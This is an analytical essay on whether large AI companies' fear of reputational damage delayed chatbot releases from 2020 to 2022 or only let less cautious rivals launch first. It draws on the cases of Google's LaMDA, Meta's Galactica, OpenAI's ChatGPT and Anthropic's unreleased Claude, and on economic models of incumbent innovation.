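# When large AI companies hold back for fear of reputational damage: delayed deployment, or first place for less cautious rivals?

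## Why a large company has more to lose from a bad launch

A company shows reputational caution when it holds back or limits a product because the product's failures would damage trust in the company and its other products. The best-known case in artificial intelligence is Google, whose researchers were pressing it to release an advanced chatbot as early as 2020. Google declined, and OpenAI, a startup founded in 2015, reached a mass audience first when it released ChatGPT in late 2022.

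People draw opposite lessons from that sequence. Google's caution may have given the public some time, or it may only have let a company with less to lose take first place. The answer matters to anyone who hopes that large companies' concern for their reputations will slow the technology.

An incumbent here means an established company with large existing products and revenue that a failed launch could harm. An entrant is new to a market and has little business there to protect. A large company can be an incumbent in one market and an entrant in another. Frontier deployment means making a system with the most advanced capabilities of its time available to people outside the company. Describing such a system in a research paper does not count as deployment.

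### What a company releases, and how

Most of the systems at issue are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. This lets them write, answer questions and hold a conversation, but their fluent text is not necessarily true or decent. When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it tends to make up something plausible, which researchers call a hallucination. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it further to favour the kind rated more highly. RLHF makes a chatbot more helpful and less offensive, but does not make it reliable.

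A company that has built such a model can choose how much access to give. Under staged release, it gives access to a few users first and widens access as it tests its safeguards. At the other extreme, it releases open weights, which means publishing the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run and change the model. Once others have copied the weights, the company can't withdraw them as it could a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

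How carefully a company can launch a product depends on its safety capacity, meaning the staff, testing, monitoring and incident response it can apply. Some developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and the safeguards they require before release.

### Four motives that look alike from outside

About a week after ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company-wide meeting whether Google was losing its edge to less cautious startups. According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which drew on CNBC's reporting, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that a chatbot's mistakes could taint users' view of Google's more trusted products. Entrepreneur quoted Dean as saying that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its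 Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* pointed out that Google supplies search results to billions of people. Someone who sees a Google chatbot make things up may start to doubt those results too. The executives also had a precedent in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users goaded it into praising Hitler.

Concern about harm is a separate motive from fear of reputational damage, because the harm falls on people outside the company. If a chatbot helps an anonymous swindler write convincing letters, nobody may ever trace the harm to its maker. A chatbot can also embarrass its maker by giving a silly answer on stage, which hurts no one else. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that Google's leadership cited harm when it turned down even a limited release of an early chatbot. Gaurav Nemade, a former product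 manager, said the reason was that the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

Google also cited product quality. A spokesman told the same reporters that a working research prototype is still far from something people can rely on and use safely every day. Pichai was still making a version of this argument in October 2025, when NDTV reported him as saying that the chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product". People might have accepted the same software from a company without Google's name, so this concern about quality is hard to separate from concern about reputation.

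The remaining motive is reluctance to undercut one's own business. Google earns its money largely from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers in a paragraph gives people fewer reasons to look at them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its annual report for 2022 that new products built on AI "could affect our monetization trends", and it listed harm to its brands among the risks of AI products. Neither statement proves much about motive, since companies routinely list anything that might go wrong, but Alphabet was evidently aware of both risks.

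Public statements seldom show which motive is behind a delay. When a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company was testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe", she mentioned quality and harm but not reputation or existing sales. The event that ends the delay is a better guide. A company concerned about quality should launch when its own tests go well, whatever its rivals are doing. If it fears for its reputation, it should become less cautious once the public is used to chatbots making mistakes, and if it fears for its existing sales, it should launch when a rival begins to take them anyway. Concern about harm should depend least on what rivals do, though even a conscientious company might reason that one more chatbot adds little harm once a similar one is freely available.

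Companies are sometimes slow to launch a product because they have not invested enough in it, rather than because they are holding it back. Search Engine Land, in *Sergey Brin*, quoted the Google co-founder as saying that the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, which is reputational caution. But Brin also said that Google had underinvested and had not taken the opportunity seriously enough after its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

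### Arrow's replacement effect

Economists have spent sixty years studying why companies are reluctant to undercut their own business. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) asked whether an invention that lowers the cost of making a product is worth more to a monopolist that already sells the product or to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains only P′ − P, because the new profit replaces the old. If the invention is large enough to make the old method uncompetitive, the outside inventor earns all of P′. With an old profit of 10 and a new profit of 12, the monopolist gains 2 and the outsider gains 12. For smaller inventions, the old method still limits what the outsider can charge, but Arrow proved that the outsider still gains more.

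The economist Jean Tirole later coined the name "replacement effect". Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, restated the idea as common sense: a firm that earns substantial profits has an interest in the status quo and is less likely to start a disruption. Shapiro contrasted this with Joseph Schumpeter's older view that large firms have both more reason and more ability to invest in research. Google fits both views fairly well. It paid for much of the research behind modern chatbots, as Schumpeter would have expected, but left the disruptive launch to another company. Arrow wrote about the incentive to invent, and Google had already invented, but the same comparison applies to launching. The incentive depends on the profit with the new product minus the profit without it.

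Two of Arrow's assumptions fit the chatbot case badly. One is that only the monopolist could invent in its market. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006) surveys what happens when a rival can invent first, starting from a model that Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982. An incumbent that invents first stays a monopolist, while one that loses the race becomes one of two competitors. Two competitors usually earn less in total than a monopolist would, so the incumbent has more to lose than the newcomer has to gain. The threat of entry can therefore make a reluctant incumbent more eager to invent than the newcomer. Gilbert also noted that this result weakens when success in research is uncertain and the new technology would make the old one obsolete.

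Arrow's other awkward assumption is that the invention only makes an existing product cheaper. Gilbert found no general rule for who has the stronger incentive to develop a new product, because an incumbent can sell both the old and the new and earn more from the pair than a newcomer earns from the new one alone. The newcomer's incentive is clearly stronger when the new product makes the old one obsolete. In 2022 nobody knew whether chatbots would make search obsolete.

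Field evidence suggests that the replacement effect can be large. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) fitted a model of competition to data on makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998. The incumbents innovated less than the entrants, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate first. Fear of eating into their own sales explained at least 57% of the gap. Disk drives can't produce offensive output as a chatbot can, so incumbents can evidently be slow without fearing a scandal. An incumbent's slowness is therefore weak evidence of reputational caution.

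### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how fear for reputation alone can lead two companies facing the same choice to decide differently. The figures are illustrative except for the large firm's revenue, which matches the roughly $283 billion Alphabet reported for 2022.

Suppose a chatbot is worth $1 billion to whoever launches it and has a 20% chance of causing a scandal. A scandal would cost a large firm 5% of its revenue, or about $14 billion. The firm's expected loss is therefore about $2.8 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion gain, so it waits. A startup worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $0.2 billion. It launches, even if its software and its managers' scruples are the same as the large firm's.

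Now suppose a rival has launched, and waiting would cost the large firm 2% of its revenue, about $5.7 billion, as customers leave. Even if the rival has already taken the whole $1 billion prize, launching is now the better option, because its expected cost is $2.8 billion, about half the cost of waiting.

The same figures imply that the large firm will accept a chance of scandal of up to about 7% before the rival launches ($1 billion divided by $14 billion) and up to 40% afterwards. The chatbot's risk starts at 20%, so before the rival launches, the firm has a reason to keep testing until the risk falls to 7%. After the rival launches, the firm can expect to gain from releasing the chatbot without that testing, even though the chatbot has not improved.

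This comparison depends mostly on the 5% figure. If a scandal would cost the large firm less than about 1.8% of revenue, it should launch at once, and the contrast with the startup disappears. Nobody has a good estimate of that cost for a company like Google. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public, which matters most for the startup, because a firm whose assets cannot cover the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. The large firm may also take a long time to change its mind. *Disruptive Timing* models an entrant that chooses when to introduce a new technology and an incumbent that chooses whether and when to switch to it. In this model, the entrant's timing can delay the incumbent's response or prevent it altogether.

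### Telling delay from displacement

Caution causes delay when the public gets a capability later than it otherwise would, and displacement when it changes who releases the capability first but has little effect on when. Many real cases will involve both. If an incumbent could have launched one January and an entrant launched the following January, the public waited a year and the incumbent lost first place.

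To measure how long a company held back a product, we need to know when it launched and when it could have launched. The launch date is easy to look up, but the earlier date is a matter of judgment, and the people best placed to judge have an interest in the answer. The researchers who built Google's chatbot thought it fit for a public demonstration more than two years before Google announced a public chatbot. Pichai, in remarks reported by NDTV, said that without OpenAI's move Google would probably have launched "maybe a few months down the line". If the researchers were right, Google's caution may have kept chatbots from the public for a year or two. On Pichai's account, it didn't delay public access at all, because OpenAI would have launched first even if Google had been willing to launch.

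Launch dates don't show how well a company handled its launch. A rival that launches first does little damage if it tests its product as thoroughly as the cautious company would have, but a good deal if it has no staff to handle complaints. So the evidence has to cover what the first company did before release, how widely it opened access at the start, and how it responded when things went wrong.

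An incumbent's unilateral restraint, in which it slows down or withholds a system while its rivals remain free to proceed, may survive a rival's launch or collapse within weeks. If it collapses, the incumbent may release a hastier product than the one it originally withheld. The pressure to abandon restraint depends on the first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in users, data, talent or standing from releasing first. Pichai played down this advantage in early 2023, when he reminded staff that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market and had earned users' trust over time. He had a strong incentive to say so at the time, but Google had itself entered web search late.

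New entrants are not necessarily careless. Alphabet complained to investors that lesser-known competitors can interpret the law aggressively without the scrutiny it receives, and some surely do. But a startup with one product stakes its whole reputation on it, and its founders may care about harm for its own sake. OpenAI had no search business to protect when it built GPT-2, an early language model. According to Fox Business, it gave a version to researchers but at first withheld the model from the public, out of concern that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text on a massive scale. The team behind Google's chatbot asked for a similar limited release, but Google's leadership refused.

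## Chatbots that Google and Meta held back or withdrew, 2020 to 2022

Microsoft launched Tay, a research chatbot, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. By Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so people who set out to corrupt it could do so within a day.

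Google's researchers trained their chatbots on text they had collected beforehand, and users could not retrain the chatbots by talking to them. But users could still provoke a chatbot into producing something vile, and people who saw a screenshot could not tell from it how the chatbot had been trained. Fox Business reports that some Google employees had Tay in mind while the company was developing its own chatbot in private.

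### Meena and the first refusals

The chatbot that Google announced as Meena on 28 January 2020 began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer then working on YouTube. It had 2.6 billion parameters, and De Freitas and his colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, tested how well Meena talked by collecting about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots, including Meena. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to what the other person had written. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks, so it isn't specific. Without the second criterion, a very dull program could score well, since one that answered every question with "I don't know" and every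 statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. On the average of the two measures, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and the best of the older chatbots scored 56%.

The score has little to do with what went wrong with Tay, because a sensible, specific reply can still be false or racist, and the researchers gave nobody a reason to provoke the model. In their announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave safety and bias as the reasons for not offering an outside demo. They added that Google might publish the trained model in the coming months to help other researchers.

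Google never published the weights, but it is odd that it considered doing so if misuse was its main worry, since it could not have taken them back. A demo would have put every bad reply directly under Google's name. A company that feared embarrassment more than misuse would therefore prefer publishing the weights to offering a demo, though one tentative line in a blog post is thin evidence of Google's motives.

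Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, joined the project, and the team rebuilt the chatbot with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business, he and De Freitas pressed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. More than 500 million people a month were using Assistant for everyday tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA's answers, but executives would not let the public try the chatbot.

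The requests carried very different risks. If Assistant had started making things up, it would have done so to hundreds of millions of people who had never asked to take part in an experiment, so Google's refusal is easy to understand. But Google also refused to let a small group of outside researchers use the prototype, which would have put its reputation at much less risk because researchers expect prototypes to be flawed.

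### The Gebru dispute and the departures

In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her. By her account, she had refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and had complained to colleagues about the matter. Google said that it had not fired her and that the research wasn't rigorous enough. Whoever was right, the dispute over language models damaged Google's reputation before the public had used its chatbot. If the chatbot had later failed, people would have asked why Google had parted with someone who warned about the risks.

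In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference, showing two prerecorded conversations in which it played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared the examples only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai, so he had probably not spent long deciding whether to launch it. In the accompanying blog post, *LaMDA*, Google called minimising risks such as bias, hateful language and misleading information its highest priority. It gave no date for a product.

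De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year. Pichai had asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They founded Character Technologies, which built role-playing chatbots on similar technology. Shazeer later explained the decision in an interview with a venture capital firm, *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023). He said the chatbot had been a viral sensation inside Google, but there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He had an incentive to make Google sound timid, because he was by then promoting a startup that prided itself on launching things. But he had also experienced the refusals firsthand, unlike most others who have discussed them publicly.

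### How ready LaMDA was

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper that Google published in January 2022, is the best evidence on quality from before ChatGPT. It describes a model with 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena had. The model drafts several replies to each message and predicts how people would rate each draft for safety. The system discards drafts that fall below a threshold and picks the most sensible, specific and interesting of the rest.

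In a further stage, the model checks facts by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and then rewrites its draft. In one example, a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the first draft named her as an inspiration for the painter Joan Miró, although Miró's career began in 1918 and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibition in the 1970s. After two searches found no support for the claim, the model replaced it with one about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

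Even when LaMDA could use search tools, reviewers could trace only 73.2% of its factual replies to a known source. When the researchers had it play Mount Everest for educational purposes, about 30% of its replies contained facts that nobody could trace to a known source. LaMDA remained far behind crowd workers with the same search tools on safety and sourcing. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that this was not the final version, and called their work a recipe for eventually making production-ready ones.

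A failure rate of more than one in four is a reasonable ground for delay at a company that people rely on for correct answers. But the paper can't show that LaMDA was worse than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released ten months later, because nobody had run the same test on ChatGPT. The paper also gives no reason to deny access to outside researchers, who might have helped find the faults.

### Lemoine and a chatbot for talking about dogs

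Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, told reporters in an account carried by Fox Business that Google had considered releasing a version at its May conference. He said the company decided against it when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with the chatbot, and said his concerns lacked merit. His word is the only evidence that he delayed the launch, and the claim gives him a large part in the story. Fortune (2023) reported that in early 2023 he wrote that the technology was "incredibly experimental" and that releasing it then was dangerous.

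Google did announce an app called AI Test Kitchen at that conference. Ghahramani (2022) said in *Understanding the world through language* that the company would open it gradually to small groups of people. The rollout began three and a half months later, on 25 August, in the United States, and people had to request access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

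Admitted users could try LaMDA only through set demos, three of which Google (2022) described in its October announcement for New Zealand. In the first, a user could name a place and explore it in imagination. In the second, a user could give a goal and get a list of subtasks. The third offered an open-ended conversation only about dogs, to test whether LaMDA would stay on the subject when people tried to lead it away. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google had been testing the model internally for a year, and its specialists in provoking failures had still found subtle but harmful output, including stereotypes about gender and culture. Filters and other safeguards had reduced the risk without eliminating it.

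This is a very strict form of staged release. It seems to have worked as a way of avoiding scandal, since a chatbot that will only discuss dogs is unlikely to say anything embarrassing. But the same post called outside feedback "the next, most helpful step" for improving LaMDA, and an app this narrow, open to so few people, could collect little of it.

### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, released more than Google did. Its chatbot BlenderBot 3 came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, but few people cared. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe" and blamed Meta for being "overly careful about content moderation", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Despite that caution, some of the chatbot's answers were embarrassing. According to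 The New York Times (2023), it claimed that Donald Trump was still president and called Meta's own chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "creepy".

In November Meta tried again with Galactica, a language model for scientists that could write academic articles and solve mathematical problems. When someone asked for a research paper on the history of bears in space, Galactica wrote one. Scientists and others were appalled at how plausible its false text looked, and some of the text was also offensive. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. VentureBeat reports that LeCun kept defending the model on Twitter and complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". According to Fortune (2023), Meta's official position was that feedback from both releases would improve later work.

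ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica. It also made things up, but within five days it had more than a million users. A Google employee quoted in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* explained the difference in reception by saying that people saw OpenAI as fresher, with "fewer sins to pay for" than the incumbents. If so, large companies were right to expect that the public would punish them for errors it forgave in a startup.

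Meta and OpenAI also presented their products differently, which makes the two harder to compare. Meta offered Galactica as a tool for science, where invented facts are among the worst faults a text can have. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said within two weeks of ChatGPT's launch that it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important. Perhaps a large company could also have released a flawed chatbot without much damage to its reputation if it had promised as little. BlenderBot is the only possible test of this from 2022, and people mostly ignored it.

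After the hostile reaction to Galactica, Meta became more careful about who received its models. When it released its language model Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get it. LeCun explained that the last time Meta had made a model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" (reproduced in AIPressRoom's *What Meta learned from Galactica*). A week after the release, someone posted a download link to Llama's weights on the message board 4chan, and Meta could no longer enforce the restriction.

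### What Google's leaders said in 2022 and in 2026

At the December 2022 meeting where Jeff Dean spoke of reputational risk, staff asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity for Google, which had had LaMDA for a while. Dean also said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout, according to the CNBC report carried by Newsio. His example of a made-up answer was that elephants lay the largest eggs of any animal. He said factual errors mattered most for anything resembling search, and bias and toxicity for other uses. Pichai said Google had to balance being bold with being responsible and had a lot planned for 2023.

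Dean gave reputation and quality as reasons at the same meeting, and he probably believed both. He also said that Google had so far used its language models "under the covers". The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* gives the example of technology from the LaMDA work, which helped Google's search engine detect when a person might need personal help and direct them to an organisation that offered it.

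Pichai gave a fuller account in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe cofounder John Collison. He said Google had not left the Transformer in the laboratory after inventing it, but had put it straight into Search, where it produced some of the biggest quality improvements of that period. He said Google had even conceived the product that became ChatGPT, in the form of LaMDA. But the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google had no complete version trained with RLHF. He added that, because Google was used to measuring search quality, it perhaps had a higher bar for releases. In some alternative history, he said, Google probably shipped the product "nine months later or something like that".

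The technical record supports part of this. The LaMDA team used people's ratings to filter replies and to select good conversations for further training, but its January 2022 paper describes no reinforcement learning. The remark about toxicity is harder to check because Pichai did not say which version he saw or when. In an October 2022 post, Google described the harmful output its testers were still finding as subtle. That sounds milder, but it came after a year of testing and with filters in place.

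### Weighing the explanations

Product quality is the best-documented reason for Google's restraint in 2022, but the restraint also affected quality. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI* that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Its advantage came from releasing its models to the public, which had given it two years of feedback from users. Google kept its chatbot from the public, so it learned less about how to make it fit for release. It could have paid for much more feedback without releasing anything, and its failure to do so looks like the underinvestment that Sergey Brin has admitted to. Brin (2025) told a Stanford audience in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that Google had also underinvested in computing power.

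Google's explanation for its change of course also suggests that quality was not the only reason it had held back. In February 2023, when it gave testers Bard, its chatbot answer to ChatGPT, Google said that it often reassesses its conditions for release, according to the Fox Business article. It said it had wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Google lowered its standard in response to public excitement, so that standard must have depended on something besides the software.

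Fear of reputational damage explains more of the record than anything else. It fits the refusals from 2020 onwards, the dogs-only demo, and Google's willingness to use language models inside Search, where a mistake makes the results slightly worse but doesn't give users an insulting reply to post online. Dean, Brin and Shazeer all described this fear, although Dean defended Google's caution, Brin regretted it and Shazeer had quit over it. But they did so only after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was more comfortable for a Google executive to say the company had been protecting its name than to say it had failed to see what was coming. Pichai came close to admitting that failure in 2026, when he said that the importance of chatbots had not been entirely obvious and that Google may have missed a signal in how quickly the models were improving at writing code.

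There is much less evidence that Google was protecting its search advertising. Fox Business, citing current and former employees and others, reports that executives feared public demos could harm both Google's reputation and its advertising business. They may have expected chatbots to replace searches, or only feared that a scandal would put people off Google. Meena, a small model trained on social media conversations, was no threat to search in 2020, yet Google refused to release it. Meta had no search engine to protect and still withdrew Galactica within three days. The motive is more plausible by 2022, since LaMDA could look things up and Google was internally demonstrating search with generated answers. Nothing on the public record rules it out for that year.

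Slow internal review played a part. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews over the years, and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons. But reviewers apply a standard that somebody has set, and slowness doesn't explain why Google kept refusing a wider release. At Meta, inattention may have mattered more. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had spent 2022 turning the company towards virtual reality, and could have neglected chatbots without considering the risk to its brand. LeCun, however, presented the large companies' absence from the market as a choice, and was quoted in Popular Science as saying that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups all had models much like ChatGPT.

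The evidence cannot separate fear for reputation from concern about harm. A racist answer hurts the reader and embarrasses the company, so either motive would lead a company to add the same filters and delay release. *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly* (Curry, 2022) quotes James Manyika, Google's senior vice president of technology and society, speaking in December 2022 of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges", which could refer to either. The only evidence that points away from concern about harm is the musing about publishing Meena's weights, and it is weak.

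The length of Google's delay depends on the starting date. ChatGPT came 34 months after the Meena announcement, 18 months after Pichai presented LaMDA, and a little over six months after the conference at which Lemoine says Google nearly released it. The 34-month figure overstates the researchers' case, because Meena was far weaker than ChatGPT and an early demo would not have given people the same capability. If Pichai is right that LaMDA was still unfit for release, caution caused almost no delay, except to the extent that collecting so little feedback slowed Google's improvements.

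His nine months are a guess at when Google would have launched if OpenAI had not. The figure estimates how far OpenAI brought Google's launch forward, not how long Google had already been holding back. He didn't say when the nine months begin, but counted from ChatGPT's launch, they end in August 2023. In October 2025, six months before he gave that figure, he had put the gap at "maybe a few months".

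## Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT first and Anthropic did not launch Claude

Pichai's estimates treat the date of ChatGPT's launch as fixed, but OpenAI had planned to release a chatbot some months later. It hurried because it feared that a rival would release one first. The rival was apparently Anthropic, another startup, which had already built a chatbot called Claude and chosen not to release it.

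### Thirteen days in November

Kevin Roose described OpenAI's decision in a New York Times column of 3 February 2023, which Picciano (2023) reproduced in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, its next language model, and planned to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November an executive told staff that the company would release a free public chatbot in two weeks. According to Roose's sources, some leaders worried that rivals would upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also reasoned that releasing an older model quickly would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one.

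OpenAI staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and launched it as ChatGPT thirteen days later. Most of the product already existed, since the underlying model had finished training in early 2022, according to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2022).

Roose did not say which rivals the executives had in mind, but Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), an investigation by Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang, named Anthropic. Four people familiar with the matter said, in the text carried by Daily Sabah, that rumours of Anthropic's project reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that Sam Altman then told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the mood as "we got to ship this in two weeks". Until then, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4.

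The two accounts agree on the timing and on OpenAI's fear of a rival. Anthropic's part depends on anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters more than three years later, when the two companies were openly hostile and competing to go public first. Google may also have been among the rivals that worried OpenAI's executives in 2022.

Some OpenAI employees doubted that the chatbot would succeed. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had pulled Galactica after three days. Staff who worked with newer systems every day also thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, though a boring product does a startup little harm.

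### The chatbot Anthropic kept for research

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than deploy it. By March 2023 it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

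Anthropic believed that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so it had to build such models to study them. But it also believed that showing off a powerful model might speed up a competitive race, and that such races could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Keeping Claude private let its researchers work on an advanced model without showing rivals what was possible, as long as the rivals didn't hear about it.

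On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race", NDTV reported. He said such a race would have left too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had launched and the race had begun, he said, Anthropic could release its own model, "but probably the world gained a few months". He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

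This motive differs from the one that best explains Google's behaviour. Anthropic had no search engine whose reputation an offensive chatbot could damage. Its stated concern was harm, particularly the harm other companies might do if Claude's release led them to hurry. Its later behaviour is consistent with that concern, since a company that fears starting a race has much less reason to wait once another company has started it. But a small company that wasn't ready to run a consumer product would have done the same. Anthropic itself gave both explanations of the decision, after ChatGPT had succeeded.

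The commercial cost of waiting is also hard to judge. Roose estimated that ChatGPT was costing OpenAI millions of dollars a week, and it often went down for lack of processing power, even with Microsoft's backing. Anthropic was then reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. A product as popular as ChatGPT would have strained the company badly, though it would also have attracted investors, as ChatGPT did when Microsoft agreed a $10 billion deal with OpenAI. Reuters reported that Anthropic spent about three years catching up, until an update to its coding tool turned the contest in its favor in late 2025.

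### Months gained and months lost

If rumours about Claude made OpenAI hurry, Anthropic helped cause the launch it had hoped not to provoke. Reuters opened its investigation by suggesting that without the rivalry between the two companies, "the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly". Amodei thinks his company's restraint gained the world time. They could both be right, because Reuters compares what happened with a world without the rivalry, while Amodei compares it with one in which Anthropic did not hold Claude back.

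If Anthropic would otherwise have launched Claude at the start of August 2022, a few months after training it, its decision to wait gained the world the four months until ChatGPT appeared on 30 November. The gain was at most about nine months, which assumes that Anthropic finished training at the beginning of March and could have launched the same day, although no company launches that quickly.

If Anthropic had never built a chatbot, or if OpenAI had never heard about it, OpenAI might have kept to its idea of launching in March 2023. If so, Anthropic's project brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by three to four months.

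So Anthropic may have lost the world about as much time by building Claude as it gained by withholding it. Amodei's figure covers only the decision to withhold, which is fair enough for judging whether Anthropic should have released a model it already had. But it leaves out whether a company worried about a race should have trained the model at all, when rumours about unreleased products spread easily between companies whose staff used to work together.

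The estimate of time lost is the less certain of the two. OpenAI officials had considered launching in March 2023, but software is often late. In January, another rival could have alarmed them into launching early. A March launch would also have introduced the public to chatbots through GPT-4, a much stronger model, so people would have had a little more time before a bigger jump in capability.

Another problem with Anthropic's restraint was that outsiders couldn't see it. To them, a company holding back a finished chatbot looks the same as one about to launch. Reuters reported that OpenAI had heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If Anthropic had publicly promised to wait until somebody else went first, Altman might have felt less need to rush. But he might instead have rushed sooner, because every competitor would have learned from the promise that such a chatbot was already possible.

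### GPT-2, a slower release

How much harm OpenAI did by going first depends partly on whether it was less careful than the companies that waited. Its history suggests it was not. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, which became the field's best-known example of staged release. It published only a small version with 124 million parameters in February, then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model with 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the aim was to leave time between releases to analyse the risks and benefits as the models grew.

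While OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, four outside institutions studied it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Cornell University studied how easily its text could fool people, the Middlebury Institute how extremists could use it, the University of Oregon its bias, and the University of Texas whether software could detect its output. OpenAI published the results in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. People surveyed by Cornell gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size up and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the version before it, OpenAI was more inclined to release it. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

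Many machine learning researchers thought the exercise was a publicity stunt, according to a retrospective by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Policy specialists mostly liked it. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute adopted a staged release for a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted".

Still, others followed OpenAI's restraint for a while. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had publicly released a full-size model. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Between August and November other developers released larger models. The restraint had therefore held across the field for about six months, among a fairly small group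 of people who could persuade one another and had no mass market to compete for.

Unlike GPT-2, ChatGPT was opened to the public all at once, two weeks after OpenAI told its own staff about the launch. This was partly excusable because OpenAI could tighten ChatGPT's safeguards or switch it off, which it could not do with GPT-2's published weights. Launching an older model before GPT-4 could even count as a kind of staging. But the executives Roose described wanted speed and feedback, and feared being upstaged. Roose does not mention a plan to test the risks of one model before moving to the next.

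### The safeguards and the board

OpenAI put much work into how ChatGPT behaved. According to its launch announcement, trainers first wrote example conversations for the model to learn from, playing both the user and the assistant. For RLHF, the next step, OpenAI used trainers' rankings of alternative replies to build a second model that scored replies, and trained the chatbot to score highly. A separate filter warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content.

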